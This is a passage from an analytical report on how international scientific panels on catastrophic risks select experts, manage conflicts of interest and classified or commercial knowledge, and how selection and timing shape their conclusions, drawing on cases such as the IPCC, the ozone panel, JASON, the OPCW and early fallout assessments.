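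The IPCC asks about posts in government agencies. But a scientist at a state oil ministry, much like Babiker, has a salary that doesn't depend on the report and an employer with a strong interest in it. The IPCC's clearest rule about governments is that people who prepare a report should avoid approving its text on a government's behalf. A panel of state delegations could hardly adopt that rule, because the delegates who approve the report may also have helped write it.

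The American rule on sponsors wouldn't exclude the nuclear war panel's two members who work at weapons laboratories, because their governments didn't commission the study and its main purpose isn't to review their laboratories' work. They could still find it awkward to put their names to a sentence that embarrassed their employers, and their colleagues may need to know what the two are free to say.

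Career stakes are even harder to regulate. The Academies once announced a committee of 13 on whether federally funded research still needs monkeys and other primates. According to the Animal Welfare Institute's *National Academies’ Curious Conflict of Interest Criteria*, ten members had used animals in their research and only three had expertise in the alternatives. The institute campaigns on the subject, but the count is a fair reason for concern, because scientists who have spent decades on one method have reasons to think it necessary. Under the 2003 policy, this would ordinarily count as bias, and the remedy would be a better-balanced committee.

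Balance works less well when a panel compares catastrophes. Suppose ten specialists, two from each of five fields, rank five hazards to guide a research fund, and all of them rate their own hazard a little too high. The exaggerations roughly cancel out. But if six of the ten study AI and only one studies volcanoes, AI gets more money than it should, even though nobody on the panel has broken a rule. Excluding everyone whose field might gain would leave no specialists, but a panel could let specialists assess their own hazard and have others compare the results.

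Some experts also have a public reputation to protect. A researcher who has warned for ten years that AI could end humanity would find it painful to conclude that the danger is small, and a well-known sceptic would find it painful to conclude that it is large. The InterAcademy Partnership gives academies a checklist that asks whether past positions raise doubts about a candidate's openness to other views. But academies don't have to return the checklist, and under the Partnership's policy, the statement that members sign leaves out bias because the Partnership considers it "too subjective" to judge.

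A panel can ask members to disclose possible sources of bias without judging whether they are biased. Under the National Academies' *Policy on Composition and Balance and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), which applies to their oversight boards, members tell one another about relevant past posts and published opinions and can then participate fully in the decision. A cross-hazard panel could do the same and also have members disclose who funds their research. A few donors concerned about extreme risks from AI have funded much of the work on them, and panelists who know a study's funder can take that into account when they read it.

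## How can a panel use knowledge held by companies and security agencies?

Some people with the most serious conflicts of interest are also the only ones who know certain facts. A weapons designer has a stake in a report on nuclear war, but she may be the only candidate who knows how her country's missiles work. The panel would have to guess without her, but its other members may have to rely on claims from her that they can't check.

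### What the open literature leaves out

For nuclear war, the biggest gap is targeting. Models of nuclear winter start from an amount of smoke, which depends on how powerful the weapons are and where they land. A warhead that explodes over a city could ignite fuel, plastics and buildings for miles around, but would burn far less if it hit a missile silo in open country. Outside researchers can estimate the yields of many weapons, but they have to invent the target lists, as the scientists in the ENUWAR project did in the 1980s.

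For pandemics, a panel would want unpublished experiments, records of laboratory accidents and the findings of military biodefence programmes. Some of this would be dangerous to publish. In 2011 an American advisory board asked two journals to omit the methods from papers on how bird flu could gain the ability to spread between ferrets. The board reversed its advice the next spring, and the journals published both papers.

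For AI, much of the missing evidence comes from tests of unreleased models. In December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings, didn't name the affected algorithms, and are not publishing their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. A panel assessing whether AI could help someone attack banks or power grids would need to know which algorithms are weak and how much computing an attack takes.

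The companies have a good reason for secrecy, since a published attack could help criminals before banks have switched to safer methods. But secrecy has already caused confusion. On 2 December the US National Security Agency called the discoveries "a significant threat", while a statement it issued with two other federal bodies that day found no immediate and widespread threat, according to The Rupture Brief's article *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws* (2026). Outsiders couldn't tell which was closer to the truth. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that the week's conflicting warnings rattled markets.

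Anthropic had been much more open that July about two other attacks its model had helped find. One was on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and one was on a weakened version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither affected any system in use, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses*, so publishing them did little harm. A panel that relies on published work will therefore tend to know least about the most dangerous findings.

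### Industry engineers on the ozone panel

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, has drawn on company experts for more than 35 years. Its Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP) tells governments which substitutes work and how quickly users could switch to them. The panel has 21 members, and more than 150 unpaid experts serve on it and its five specialist committees, according to TEAP (2026). Fifteen of the 19 people on the foams committee list a company, such as Dow, DuPont or Huntsman, as their affiliation.

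Suppose an engineer named Renata Lopes designs refrigerators for a Brazilian manufacturer. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Terms of reference of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel* describe how she could join the panel.

1. The committees publish a table of the expertise they have and the expertise they lack. This year it shows a gap in household refrigeration.
2. Brazil can nominate her, or a co-chair of the refrigeration committee can suggest her to Brazil. Either way, Brazil's focal point has to be consulted.
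3. The committee's co-chairs appoint her for up to four years, after consulting the main panel. If she were joining the main panel itself, Brazil would have to nominate her and the treaty's member governments would appoint her.
4. She serves as an individual and may not take instructions from Brazil or her employer.

Government employees can serve too, as long as they don't currently represent a government under the treaty. Stephen Andersen was a senior manager at the US Environmental Protection Agency while he was the panel's founding co-chair, according to Andersen and Sherman. Bella Maranion, a current co-chair, works for the same agency, which paid for her participation, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *TEAP Members*.

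Every year, Lopes would have to declare her job, shares, patents, paid research, some of her partner's interests and who pays for her participation. The panel's declarations are online, whereas the IPCC keeps its forms secret. The panel's declarations show how close it is to industry. Two of the three co-chairs of the medical and chemicals committee have ties to producers, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Medical and Chemical TOC Members*. Takeshi Eriguchi is a senior manager at AGC, a Japanese company that makes chemicals controlled by the treaty and funds his participation. Jianjun Zhang volunteers for a Chinese association whose member companies make such chemicals.

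A member may decline to disclose an interest for reasons such as national security or commercial confidentiality, but she must then declare that she is withholding something and stay out of all discussions and decisions on related topics. This rule is sensible for a panel that deals with refrigerators, but it would work badly for one that deals with nuclear weapons, because an engineer who couldn't describe her work on launch systems would have to leave the room whenever the panel discussed them.

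### Why companies helped

Earlier attempts to learn from industry had failed. In 1979 the Rand Corporation and a US National Academy of Sciences committee both studied how far the United States could cut its use of CFCs, the main ozone-destroying chemicals. Rand put the maximum cut at 25 per cent and the committee at 50 per cent, whatever the price. People who wanted deeper cuts didn't know enough about the technology to show that companies were exaggerating the difficulty.

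The treaty gave companies a reason to cooperate more, according to Edward Parson's 2002 article *The Technology Assessment Approach to Climate Change* in Issues in Science and Technology. The treaty required a 50 per cent cut in CFCs, so companies that used them needed substitutes fast. The panel's working groups gave them access to more expertise than even the largest firm had, along with protection from antitrust law. Participants also learned where they might sell new products.

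Competitors could check one another's claims. An engineer whose company sold one CFC substitute had to defend it to people who sold others and to users who would bear the cost of switching too soon, all of whom knew enough to recognise an exaggeration. Negotiators distrusted the companies that produced CFCs, so these companies' experts could not take part until 1990, after the first assessment.

By 2002 the world had cut ozone-depleting chemicals by 95 per cent. The panel often reported that cuts could go further and faster than people had thought, and Parson found that these judgements usually proved accurate or slightly cautious. In the early 1990s, for example, its experts on halons, a group of fire-extinguishing gases, advised that existing stocks were large enough to do without new production. Governments refused the exemptions that some countries had requested, and nobody has asked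 for one since. (Representatives of civil aviation now say they intend to.)

The panel deserves only part of the credit, because the treaty's deadlines prompted the companies to take part. Ozone was also a favourable case. Few companies made CFCs, and DuPont, which had a quarter of world production, eventually accepted a phase-out, according to GESDA's *We Solved the Ozone Hole Problem 40 Years Ago*.

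### What went wrong with methyl bromide

The method worked less well for methyl bromide, a pesticide used to fumigate soil. *UNEP accused of falsifying Methyl Bromide Data* (Pearce, 1997) reports that in 1997, 22 members of the panel's methyl bromide committee accused UN officials of having "unilaterally rewritten" their draft to make substitutes look more promising. Because the complaint was about officials, choosing different experts would not have solved the problem.

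Another criticism, made by Gareau (2010), is that industry interests largely dominate the representation of civil society in ozone politics, especially when the science is uncertain. In 2003 several rich countries wanted to keep using methyl bromide after its planned ban in 2005, claiming they had no alternatives. The committee declined to rule on these claims, and governments couldn't agree and had to hold an extra meeting the following March. A 2004 review found that 11 of the committee's 39 members had served for ten years or more, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat.

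This fits Parson's explanation of why the panel succeeded elsewhere. He found that companies sent fewer serious experts when they thought they could block further controls, and shared less when a finding could make or ruin one firm. An AI panel might face both problems. Few laws force AI companies to solve a safety problem by a fixed date, and a finding that one company's training method is dangerous could be worth billions to its rivals. Even the ozone panel now struggles to keep its experts, because some companies no longer pay for travel or give staff time off for meetings.

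The ozone panel's meetings are closed to observers, and its drafts are confidential. But outsiders can check industry's claims independently by measuring the air. Governments recently asked the panel and the treaty's atmospheric scientists to examine why the emissions that countries report for HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas, differ from those that measurements imply. Outsiders have no similar way to check claims about war plans.

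### American scientists with security clearances

The United States gives some independent scientists access to secrets and publishes some of their conclusions. Congress ordered two studies of nuclear war from the National Academies, and both produced public reports.

The 2023 report examined methods for estimating the risks of nuclear war and nuclear terrorism but didn't publish a probability of war. The committee divided its work into a public first phase and a second phase for classified material, so the public report could discuss only the assumptions behind US strategy that were already public. The 2025 report covered the environmental effects of a nuclear war, from explosions and fires to smoke, climate, harvests and economies. It found large gaps in what scientists know about how much would burn and how high the smoke would rise. The law that ordered the study allowed a classified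 annex, but many of the gaps concern fires and weather, which scientists can study without a clearance.

The 1997 law on the Academies' committees requires them to publish a shortened version of any report that they can't release in full. Readers therefore learn that a secret part exists and who wrote it. They can't tell whether the secret part weakens the public conclusions, so they have to trust that the members would have objected to a misleading summary.

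JASON, a group of mostly academic scientists that has advised the US government since 1960, has done more secret work. Its members hold security clearances, spend part of the summer working together on studies and choose their own new members. In 1995 it examined whether the United States could keep its nuclear weapons reliable without testing them. The study team included four people who had spent their careers at the weapons laboratories, as well as physicists such as Freeman Dyson and Richard Garwin. It concluded that the country could do without tests, and published a summary. That summer President Clinton came out in favour of a complete test ban.

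The academics needed the designers' help to judge the weapons, but many readers wouldn't have trusted a report by the designers alone. JASON's members also had other jobs, so they could risk annoying a sponsor. In 2002 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, wanted the group to accept three new members. JASON refused, and DARPA stopped funding it. Another Pentagon office took over the funding, but the Pentagon ended its contract in 2019, and the agency responsible for nuclear weapons stepped in. A government can't easily choose JASON's members, but it can stop paying them or withhold documents.

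An international panel would find JASON hard to copy. The United States can give its own citizens security clearances, but there is no clearance that the United States, Russia and China would all accept. A Mexican chair and an American member would be entitled to see different documents, and the American couldn't discuss hers with the chair.

### Advisers on chemical weapons

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has a Scientific Advisory Board of 25 members. Member states nominate candidates, and the organisation's Director-General appoints them to serve as individuals. They rely mainly on open sources to advise on matters such as new toxic chemicals and ways to detect them.

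Their experience with Novichok nerve agents shows the limits of this. A former Soviet chemist had described the agents in print, but the board reported before the treaty's 2013 review conference that it had "insufficient information" to comment on whether they existed. Some governments almost certainly knew more. In 2018 someone used a Novichok to poison the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury, England. Governments added the agents to the treaty's list of controlled chemicals the following year.

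The OPCW handled secret evidence better in its investigation of the poisoning. After Britain asked for help, OPCW inspectors collected their own samples and sent them to laboratories that had passed the organisation's tests. The results confirmed Britain's identification of the poison. The OPCW named the chemical in a confidential report to governments but left the name out of its public summary.

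The secrecy still made it easier for Russia to dispute the findings. Its foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, announced that a Swiss laboratory had found traces of a different agent, BZ. The OPCW explained that a chemical related to BZ came from a control sample, which it had included to check the laboratory's work. That was a good explanation, but the public couldn't check it against the laboratory reports.

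### Four ways to bring in insiders

Suppose a cross-hazard panel wants to know how often missile-warning systems produce a false alarm serious enough to reach a senior commander. The people who have this information work for the armed forces of a few countries or for companies that build the systems.

A warning officer could join the panel as a *member*. She could spot naive mistakes in every draft and explain what a commander sees on the screen. But if she opposed a sentence because of something secret, she couldn't tell the other members why. They would have to accept her objection without evidence or overrule the only person who knew the relevant facts.

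She could instead appear as a *witness*, answer questions and leave the writing to others. The panel could publish her name and a transcript of what she said in open session. But the panel would lose her help with the draft, and her government could prepare her answers.

As a *reviewer*, she would read a draft and comment on it. OpenAI and Anthropic did something similar in the summer of 2025, when they ran safety tests on each other's models and published the results, according to Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025). A rival has the skill to find faults and no wish to hide them. But those models were already public, and a company would be much warier of showing a competitor an unreleased one.

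The last option is for her agency to *supply data through a trusted intermediary*, which keeps the details and passes on only a result. Say three nuclear states privately report four, one and seven serious false alarms, and the intermediary publishes the total of 12. The state that reported seven learns only that the other two had five between them. With just two states, each could work out the other's number by subtraction. The panel gets a figure it could not get otherwise, but any of the three states could have lied.

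| Option | What outsiders can verify | What secrecy costs in credibility |
|---|---|---|
| Member | Her name, employer and declared interests; not her influence on the text | Highest, because readers may suspect that secret arguments or her employer shaped any sentence |
| Witness | Who testified, and what they said in open session | Moderate; closed testimony looks like lobbying, but others write the report |
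| Reviewer | Her comments and the panel's replies, if the panel publishes them | Low for published comments, high if an agency can demand cuts without giving reasons |
| Data through an intermediary | The method and the intermediary's record; the data only if an independent test exists | Depends on trust in the intermediary, and on whether suppliers could lie undetected |

An intermediary is most useful when it can test a claim for itself, as the OPCW's laboratories did. It could also test some cryptographic attacks. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) reports that the attack on HAWK ran in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so anyone with the code could check that it recovered secret keys. The attack on AES was a subtler gain in speed, which experts had to check. If one of the December findings allows a practical attack, an intermediary could create a new key,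 ask the companies to break it and report whether they succeeded, without learning the method.

A panel cannot test targeting plans this way. For these, witnesses are probably the safest choice, especially retired officers, who no longer depend on the agency for promotion. The panel could also do without the plans by publishing results for several possible target lists. The range of results would be wide, but readers could check every step.

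### Which selection model reaches them?

State delegation is the best way to recruit people from security agencies. An official with secret knowledge needs her government's permission to share any of it, and a government that chooses its own delegate can give that permission at the same time. This is partly why UNSCEAR has so many scientists from nuclear agencies. Direct appointment can recruit the same people, but they may not be free to share what they know. Guterres put staff from an American and a Chinese weapons laboratory on the nuclear war panel, but he couldn't release them from their duty of secrecy.

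No model gives companies their own seats. The ozone panel combines government nominations with searches by committee co-chairs for missing skills, and this has reached company engineers better than the IPCC's approach has. A chair who can appoint members directly could invite them even faster. In both cases, the employer still decides what the engineers may reveal.

Letting a government choose which secrets its delegate releases weakens independence. The government could let her report a year with no false alarms but not a year with three. Everything she told the panel would be true, but the panel would still reach the wrong conclusion. Other delegations would correct her less reliably than rival engineers correct each other on the ozone panel. For example, an American delegate might know from intercepted messages that a Russian figure was wrong, but have to say nothing to protect the source.

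## Does the way experts are chosen change what a panel concludes?

If the way experts are chosen matters, groups chosen in different ways should sometimes answer the same question differently. Between 1955 and 1958, three groups assessed the dangers of radiation, including fallout from nuclear tests. An academy president chose the members of one, a British government council chose the members of another, and states chose the members of the third, UNSCEAR.

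### Three reports on fallout

Detlev Bronk, president of the US National Academy of Sciences, called together about 100 American scientists with money from the Rockefeller Foundation. They served as individuals, though some had government jobs. Shields Warren, later the first American representative on UNSCEAR, chaired the committee on disease. In March 1955, the British prime minister directed the Medical Research Council to appoint a committee under Harold Himsworth, according to the *Critique of British Medical Research Council*. Both groups had reported by the middle of 1956.

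The Atomic Energy Commission (1956), which ran the American tests, compared the British and American reports for a presidential committee on disarmament. The commission's chairman, Lewis Strauss, found them "in good agreement" except for some data on strontium-90. Every American embassy received a version of the comparison, the State Department's *Critique of the Report of the National Academy of Sciences* (1956), which describes the British conclusions as "to all intents and purposes identical" to the American ones.

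Strauss had a reason to welcome this agreement, since both groups thought that testing at the current rate did little harm. But the figures in the critique differ more than his summary suggests. (The roentgen is an old unit, roughly equal to 10 millisieverts.)

| | US National Academy of Sciences | British Medical Research Council |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the members | The academy's president | The council, on the prime minister's orders |
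| Highest acceptable average dose from man-made sources by age 30 | 10 roentgens | About 6 roentgens |
| Expected dose over 30 years if tests continued | 0.1 roentgens (range 0.02 to 0.5) | 0.026 roentgens |
| Strontium-90 in the population's bones | Acceptable up to a tenth of the limit for workers | Needs immediate attention if it rises well above a hundredth of that limit |

The two groups largely agreed on how much strontium people had in their bones, which was at most about a thousandth of the limit for workers. The Americans could accept a hundredfold increase, while the British wanted governments to act after roughly a tenfold one. So the British committee, which a government had ordered, was more cautious about strontium and the dose limit, but it was less cautious about the risk that radiation shortens lives. The Americans emphasised that radiologists died about five years earlier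 than other doctors, and the critique's writers thought the British had understated this danger.

The commission thought the American members' careers had influenced their report. Apart from the geneticists, they had all worked on industrial poisons, pollution or similar problems, and had seen industries do serious damage before anyone controlled them. Once they were satisfied about weapons tests, they turned to what a large nuclear power industry might do. This explanation of their emphasis on nuclear power is plausible, but it comes from an agency that wanted people to worry less about its tests.

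UNSCEAR's first report followed in August 1958. In a secret telegram to Washington that May, the American mission to the UN had predicted that the report would increase opposition to testing. Few of its facts were new, and many came from the academy's report. But the academy had added qualifications about the security of the West that the UN draft lacked. The draft also included an estimate that, on the worst assumptions, continued tests could cause 2,000 to 30,000 cases of leukaemia a year.

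The delegates disagreed most about what to recommend. According to the N.Z. Press Association's *Stopping A-Tests Would Benefit Health*, a Soviet proposal to call for an immediate end to nuclear tests lost by 10 votes to 3, supported only by the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia and the United Arab Republic (the union of Egypt and Syria). The committee agreed to say instead that steps to reduce people's exposure, including an end to contamination from nuclear explosions, would "act to the benefit of human health". Belgium had drafted the paragraph, and the State Department considered it the best wording available.

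An Indian proposal concerned a factual question, whether tests were the main source of the worldwide rise in contamination. Five states voted for it, five voted against and five abstained. The United States voted for it, Britain voted against and the Soviet Union abstained, so the Cold War blocs don't explain this vote.

Letting states choose the members therefore probably affected the report's recommendations more than its science. A group of Americans could qualify its findings by appealing to the security of the West, but a committee with Soviet and Indian delegates could hardly have agreed to that. The comparison is imperfect, though, because by 1958 there had been two more years of tests and measurements, and the UN General Assembly had asked for a report on the whole world. The groups also shared data and at least one prominent member, and the academy had negotiated its study with the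 Medical Research Council as well as the Atomic Energy Commission. Some of their agreement may come from these ties.

A fourth group, a committee of the Federation of American Scientists, a membership association, explained how scientists could agree on the data and still sound far apart. Its report, *The Biological Hazards of Nuclear Weapons Testing* (1957), drew pairs of opposite conclusions from the same numbers. For example, it concluded that only a small fraction of people would ever receive more than about 1 per cent of the smallest dose known to have caused bone cancer, and also that the tests up to 1956 might give 60,000 people leukaemia or bone cancer, if harm was proportional to dose. The committee considered both conclusions correct. It thought that people who valued testing would tend to call the hazard "negligible" and people who wanted a test ban would tend to call it "alarming".

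### Are eminent experts more accurate?

Selectors often rely on reputation because they assume eminent people judge better. Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011), in *Expert Status and Performance*, tested this assumption with 123 experts at six workshops in Australia and New Zealand. The topics included weeds, frogs and public health, and the participants ranged from near-beginners to people with 50 years' experience.

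The participants briefly introduced themselves, then privately rated from 0 to 10 how well they and everyone else would do. They answered five to ten factual questions in their field, for example about experimental results not yet published. They then saw one another's answers, discussed them and answered again in private.

Participants agreed closely about who the best experts were, even in workshops where most of them had just met. Yet their ratings of one another were a poor guide to accuracy. Across the six workshops, the correlation between people's ratings and the size of their errors ranged from −0.39 to 0.22 before the discussion and from −0.47 to 0.12 after it. A negative correlation means that higher-rated people made smaller errors. None of the correlations was statistically significant.

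This doesn't prove that status is useless for predicting accuracy, because in a workshop of 20 people a correlation has to reach about 0.44 to be significant, and one fell just short. Five of the six correlations after discussion were negative, and they average about −0.18. If that figure is right, status accounts for about 3 per cent of the variation in accuracy, so it is a weak basis for choosing a panel.

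Discussion made a clearer difference. Average accuracy improved after it in every workshop, and the average of the group's second answers was generally at least as good as the answers of its best-regarded member, though that member did slightly better in one workshop. Burgman and colleagues recommend testing experts on questions like the ones they will have to answer. This would be easy for questions about frogs, but a catastrophic-risk panel can't be tested on the end of civilisation because nobody can write such a test with known answers.

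Other studies have found similar results, with exceptions. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (2018) compared 76 people, most of whom had already given expert advice on the Great Barrier Reef. Their accuracy didn't clearly depend on whether they were recruited through an advertisement, a conference, a colleague's recommendation or professional networks, or on whether they worked for a government or a university. Some of these groups were small (only seven people came through the advertisement), so the study could have missed a moderate difference. People who had published at least one paper or technical report were better at judging how confident to be in their answers.

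In *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* (2023), participants judged whether published findings would hold up when other researchers repeated the work. Publications, training and experience didn't predict who was right, but statistical skill did to some extent. The more accurate participants were also more likely to mention that a claim was outside their field. A panel might benefit from looking for that habit, though it rarely appears on a CV.

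### The tournament of 2022

Unlike these studies, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held between June and October 2022, covered global catastrophes. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 169 people, of whom 89 were experts, mostly on particular risks, and 80 were superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events a year or two ahead. Participants estimated dozens of probabilities, explained their reasons and tried to persuade one another, earning money if they succeeded.

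The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) reports that the median specialist gave a 20 per cent chance of a catastrophe by 2100 and a 6 per cent chance of human extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9 per cent and 1 per cent. In percentage points, the two groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war. The forecasting tournament that produced these figures ended a month before ChatGPT came out, and participants might answer very differently now.

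Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. They suspect that participants looked for evidence to support what they already believed, because nobody could soon prove their forecasts for 2100 wrong. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not the near future, and they overestimated how worried others were.

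The tournament's format may also be to blame. Participants commenting on the institute's announcement described slow written exchanges with mostly anonymous teammates. One recalled waiting more than a week for feedback and forgetting the question in the meantime. Burgman's experts discussed questions with known answers, in person and with a facilitator. A panel that meets in person for several years might do better than the tournament, but its questions still wouldn't have known answers.

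By 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that experts forecasting in their own field and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and that both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a simple rule that assumed nothing would change, or one that extended the current trend.

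| Question | Specialists | Superforecasters | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI reaches gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% chance | 2.3% chance | It did, in July 2025 |
| AI scores as high as it did on four benchmarks, the Olympiad included (average) | 24.6% chance | 9.7% chance | It did |
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable power, 2024 | $3.50 a kilo | $4.50 a kilo | $7.50 a kilo |
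| Carbon dioxide captured from the air, 2024 | 0.60 million tonnes | 0.32 million tonnes | 0.01 million tonnes |

In all four rows, the specialists expected technology to advance faster than the superforecasters did. Their forecasts were therefore more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology. A panel drawn from only one of these groups would have been badly wrong about one of the two subjects.

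The scores also can't show whose forecasts for 2100 are right. The institute found no correlation between accuracy on the resolved questions and beliefs about long-term risk. A panel could recruit members with excellent short-term records and still have no good reason to trust their estimates of extinction risk.

### Specialists choose their hazards

Someone who thinks AI could end humanity has more reason to spend a career studying that risk than someone who thinks the danger is tiny. A panel that recruits AI safety researchers will therefore probably get people who were more worried than average before they entered the field.

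Researchers may also be too confident about their own area. In *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?* (2017), people with expertise in the particular study gave it at least a 75 per cent chance of reproducing in 63 per cent of their forecasts, compared with 51 per cent of forecasts by other cancer researchers. Those with the relevant expertise were no more accurate, and perhaps slightly less accurate.

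The mix of fields could then decide which risk a panel ranks first. For example, all 11 members of a panel might put the chance of a catastrophic engineered pandemic this century at 1 per cent, while the AI researchers among them put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5 per cent and everyone else puts it at 0.5 per cent. If the panel reports the median and five members are AI researchers, the figure for AI is 0.5 per cent and pandemics rank first. If a sixth AI researcher replaces a virologist, the median rises to 5 per cent and AI ranks first, even though there is no new evidence.

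Real estimates differ at least this much. Readers of the institute's announcement worked out that superforecasters had rated extinction from nuclear war about seven times as likely as extinction from engineered pathogens. In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord put the risk from pathogens at about 30 times that from nuclear war. Ord was estimating something slightly broader than extinction, but that hardly explains the gap. Someone following the superforecasters would put more money into preventing nuclear war, and someone following Ord would put more into biosecurity.

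However, people in the tournament who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pathogens and nuclear war, so specialists don't seem simply to exaggerate their own hazard. Perhaps the subject of catastrophic risk attracts people who are pessimistic about every hazard. If so, a panel with equal numbers of AI, nuclear and pandemic specialists might rank the hazards correctly but still overstate all of them, which matters to a government deciding how much to spend on catastrophic risks in total.

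Specialists may worry more because they know more. An engineer who has seen how a warning system fails, for example, knows something a generalist doesn't. Two forecasting results support this explanation, but neither shows whether specialists are right about events that have never happened. In the tournament, specialists gave the AI results that later happened more than twice the probability that superforecasters did. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* (2021) found that experts made smaller errors than laypeople on all four of its questions, even after adjusting for age and sex. However, laypeople are an easy group to beat, and the pandemic had already begun.

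It is also hard to tell whether the gap between experts and superforecasters in the tournament comes from expertise, from the community people belonged to or from who was willing to finish. About 42 per cent of the experts had been to a meetup of effective altruism, a movement in which many people treat extinction risk as a priority, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. Half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, and the experts who stayed may have been unusually interested in extinction risk.

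The wording of a question can affect the answer even more than who is asked. When the institute surveyed the public, estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when people were asked for odds, such as one in a million, instead of percentages. Experts would probably be less affected by the wording, but the tournament didn't test this. Two panels would have to answer identically worded questions before anyone could attribute a difference in their answers to who was on them.

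Comparisons between real panels seldom meet that standard. SCOPE in the 1980s and the US National Academies in 2025 chose members differently for their studies of nuclear war, but 40 years of climate research separate the two studies. The dispute over UNSCEAR's Fukushima report was about access to data as well as the choice of experts. A cross-hazard panel could run a fairer test on one chapter by giving two teams the same papers and questions at the same time. One team would be made up of specialists in the hazard, and the other of scientists from neighbouring fields who had never chosen to work on it. If the teams agreed on the evidence but not on the size of the risk, the panel could publish both figures and say which team gave which.

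## How long does each model take, and do governments act on the results?

A panel with good members can still report after governments have made their decisions. The table below separates the time spent choosing experts from the time spent on the assessment. Timing starts when someone requests the assessment or, for the IPCC, when a new cycle begins. Carbon Brief dates the start of the Sixth Assessment cycle to October 2015 and the Seventh to July 2023. UNSCEAR started its Fukushima assessment in May 2011. *The UNSCEAR Assessment of the Levels and Effects of Radiation Exposure*, by UNSCEAR's secretary (Crick, 2014), reports that more than 80 unpaid experts were working on it by January 2012.

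| Panel | Model | Months from mandate to named experts | Months from named experts to report | Size and task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC, Sixth Assessment | Government nomination | 30 | 40 to the first volume, 59 to the final synthesis | 721 authors, all of climate science |
| IPCC, Seventh Assessment | Government nomination | 25 | At least 32 to the first volume | 664 authors, all of climate science |
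| UNSCEAR on Fukushima | State delegation | 8 at most | 21 to the findings, 27 to the full data | More than 80 experts at first, one accident |
| SCOPE on nuclear war | Academy nomination | No single date, since people joined as the work went on | About 36 to 48 from the request | About 300 scientists, mainly climate and harvests |
| Review of the IPCC, 2010 | Academy nomination | About 2 | About 3.5 | 12 people, one organisation's procedures |
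| Pandemic panel | Direct appointment | 3.5 | 8 | 13 people, the response to one pandemic |
| UN nuclear war panel | Direct appointment | 7 | About 26 or more (due in late 2027) | 21 people, all effects of a nuclear war |
| UN AI panel | Direct appointment | 5.5 | 4.5 to a preliminary report | 40 people, AI outside the military |

The time taken varies as much within a model as between models. Academies chose the experts for the 2010 review, which took less than six months, and for the SCOPE study, which took more than three years. The pandemic panel and the nuclear war panel both use direct appointment, but the nuclear war panel will need at least three times as long to write its report. The size of the job probably explains most of the variation.

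The IPCC also does more checking. Experts review the first draft, experts and governments review the second, and governments review the final draft before approving the summary line by line, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *64th Session of the IPCC (IPCC-64)* (2026). The AI panel skipped most of these steps for its preliminary report, so its four and a half months can't be fairly compared with the IPCC's 40.

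The first column of months makes the IPCC look slower at choosing people than it is. The IPCC took 25 months to name its authors, but it spent about the first 19 electing leaders, planning and getting governments to agree on the outlines before it could ask for nominations. It named the authors about five months after that call. The nuclear war panel took five and a half months from its call, which the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs published on 3 February 2025, and the AI panel took four and a half. So choosing people takes roughly the same time whether the IPCC Bureau is sorting through 3,771 nominations or the UN Secretary-General is filling 21 seats.

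UNSCEAR can skip much of this because its states already hold their seats, and it had drafters at work within eight months. That was still far too late to help in the emergency. Before the committee began, Japan had already evacuated about 78,000 people from within 20 kilometres of the Fukushima plant and, in April 2011, ordered out some 10,000 more. Speed may matter even more with AI. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) reports the AI panel's warning that the evidence policymakers need may become clear only when it is too late to act on it.

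### Three years without a timetable

By December 2026, 41 months into the IPCC's Seventh Assessment cycle, governments were still trying to agree on its publication dates. In every earlier cycle, they had agreed within seven to 23 months of the start.

Governments disagree about whether to finish the IPCC's seventh assessment in time for the second global stocktake, which ends at a UN climate conference in November 2028. The Paris Agreement requires these reviews of collective progress every five years. In Istanbul in January 2024, governments agreed to publish the assessment's final synthesis in 2029, but not when to publish the three main volumes. They again failed to agree on those dates in Sofia, Hangzhou, Lima and Bangkok.

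Most governments want all three volumes out in 2028. They include many small island states, which expect to suffer early from rising seas, and many rich countries. Vanuatu argued that later publication would deprive countries of scientific information before important meetings, and the Netherlands thought it would make the report much less relevant to policy. These governments also deny that the schedule is rushed. Saint Kitts and Nevis pointed out that there are fewer special reports to write this time. Luxembourg added that the pandemic had slowed the Sixth Assessment, so its schedule was a poor basis for comparison.

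India, Saudi Arabia, Russia, Kenya and China are among the governments that want more time. They argue that poorer countries have too few people to review long drafts one after another, and that their scientists need longer to publish. Suppose Ruth Chebet, the invented Kenyan maize researcher, finishes a drought study in 2027 and spends a year getting it into a journal. If the deadline for new research falls before it is published, her own chapter can't cite it. Kenya's focal point, Patricia Nying'uro, has made this argument about developing countries in general. These governments also object in principle. Saudi Arabia said that the IPCC "serves a broader mandate" than supplying the stocktake, and India called the stocktake "extraneous" to the panel.

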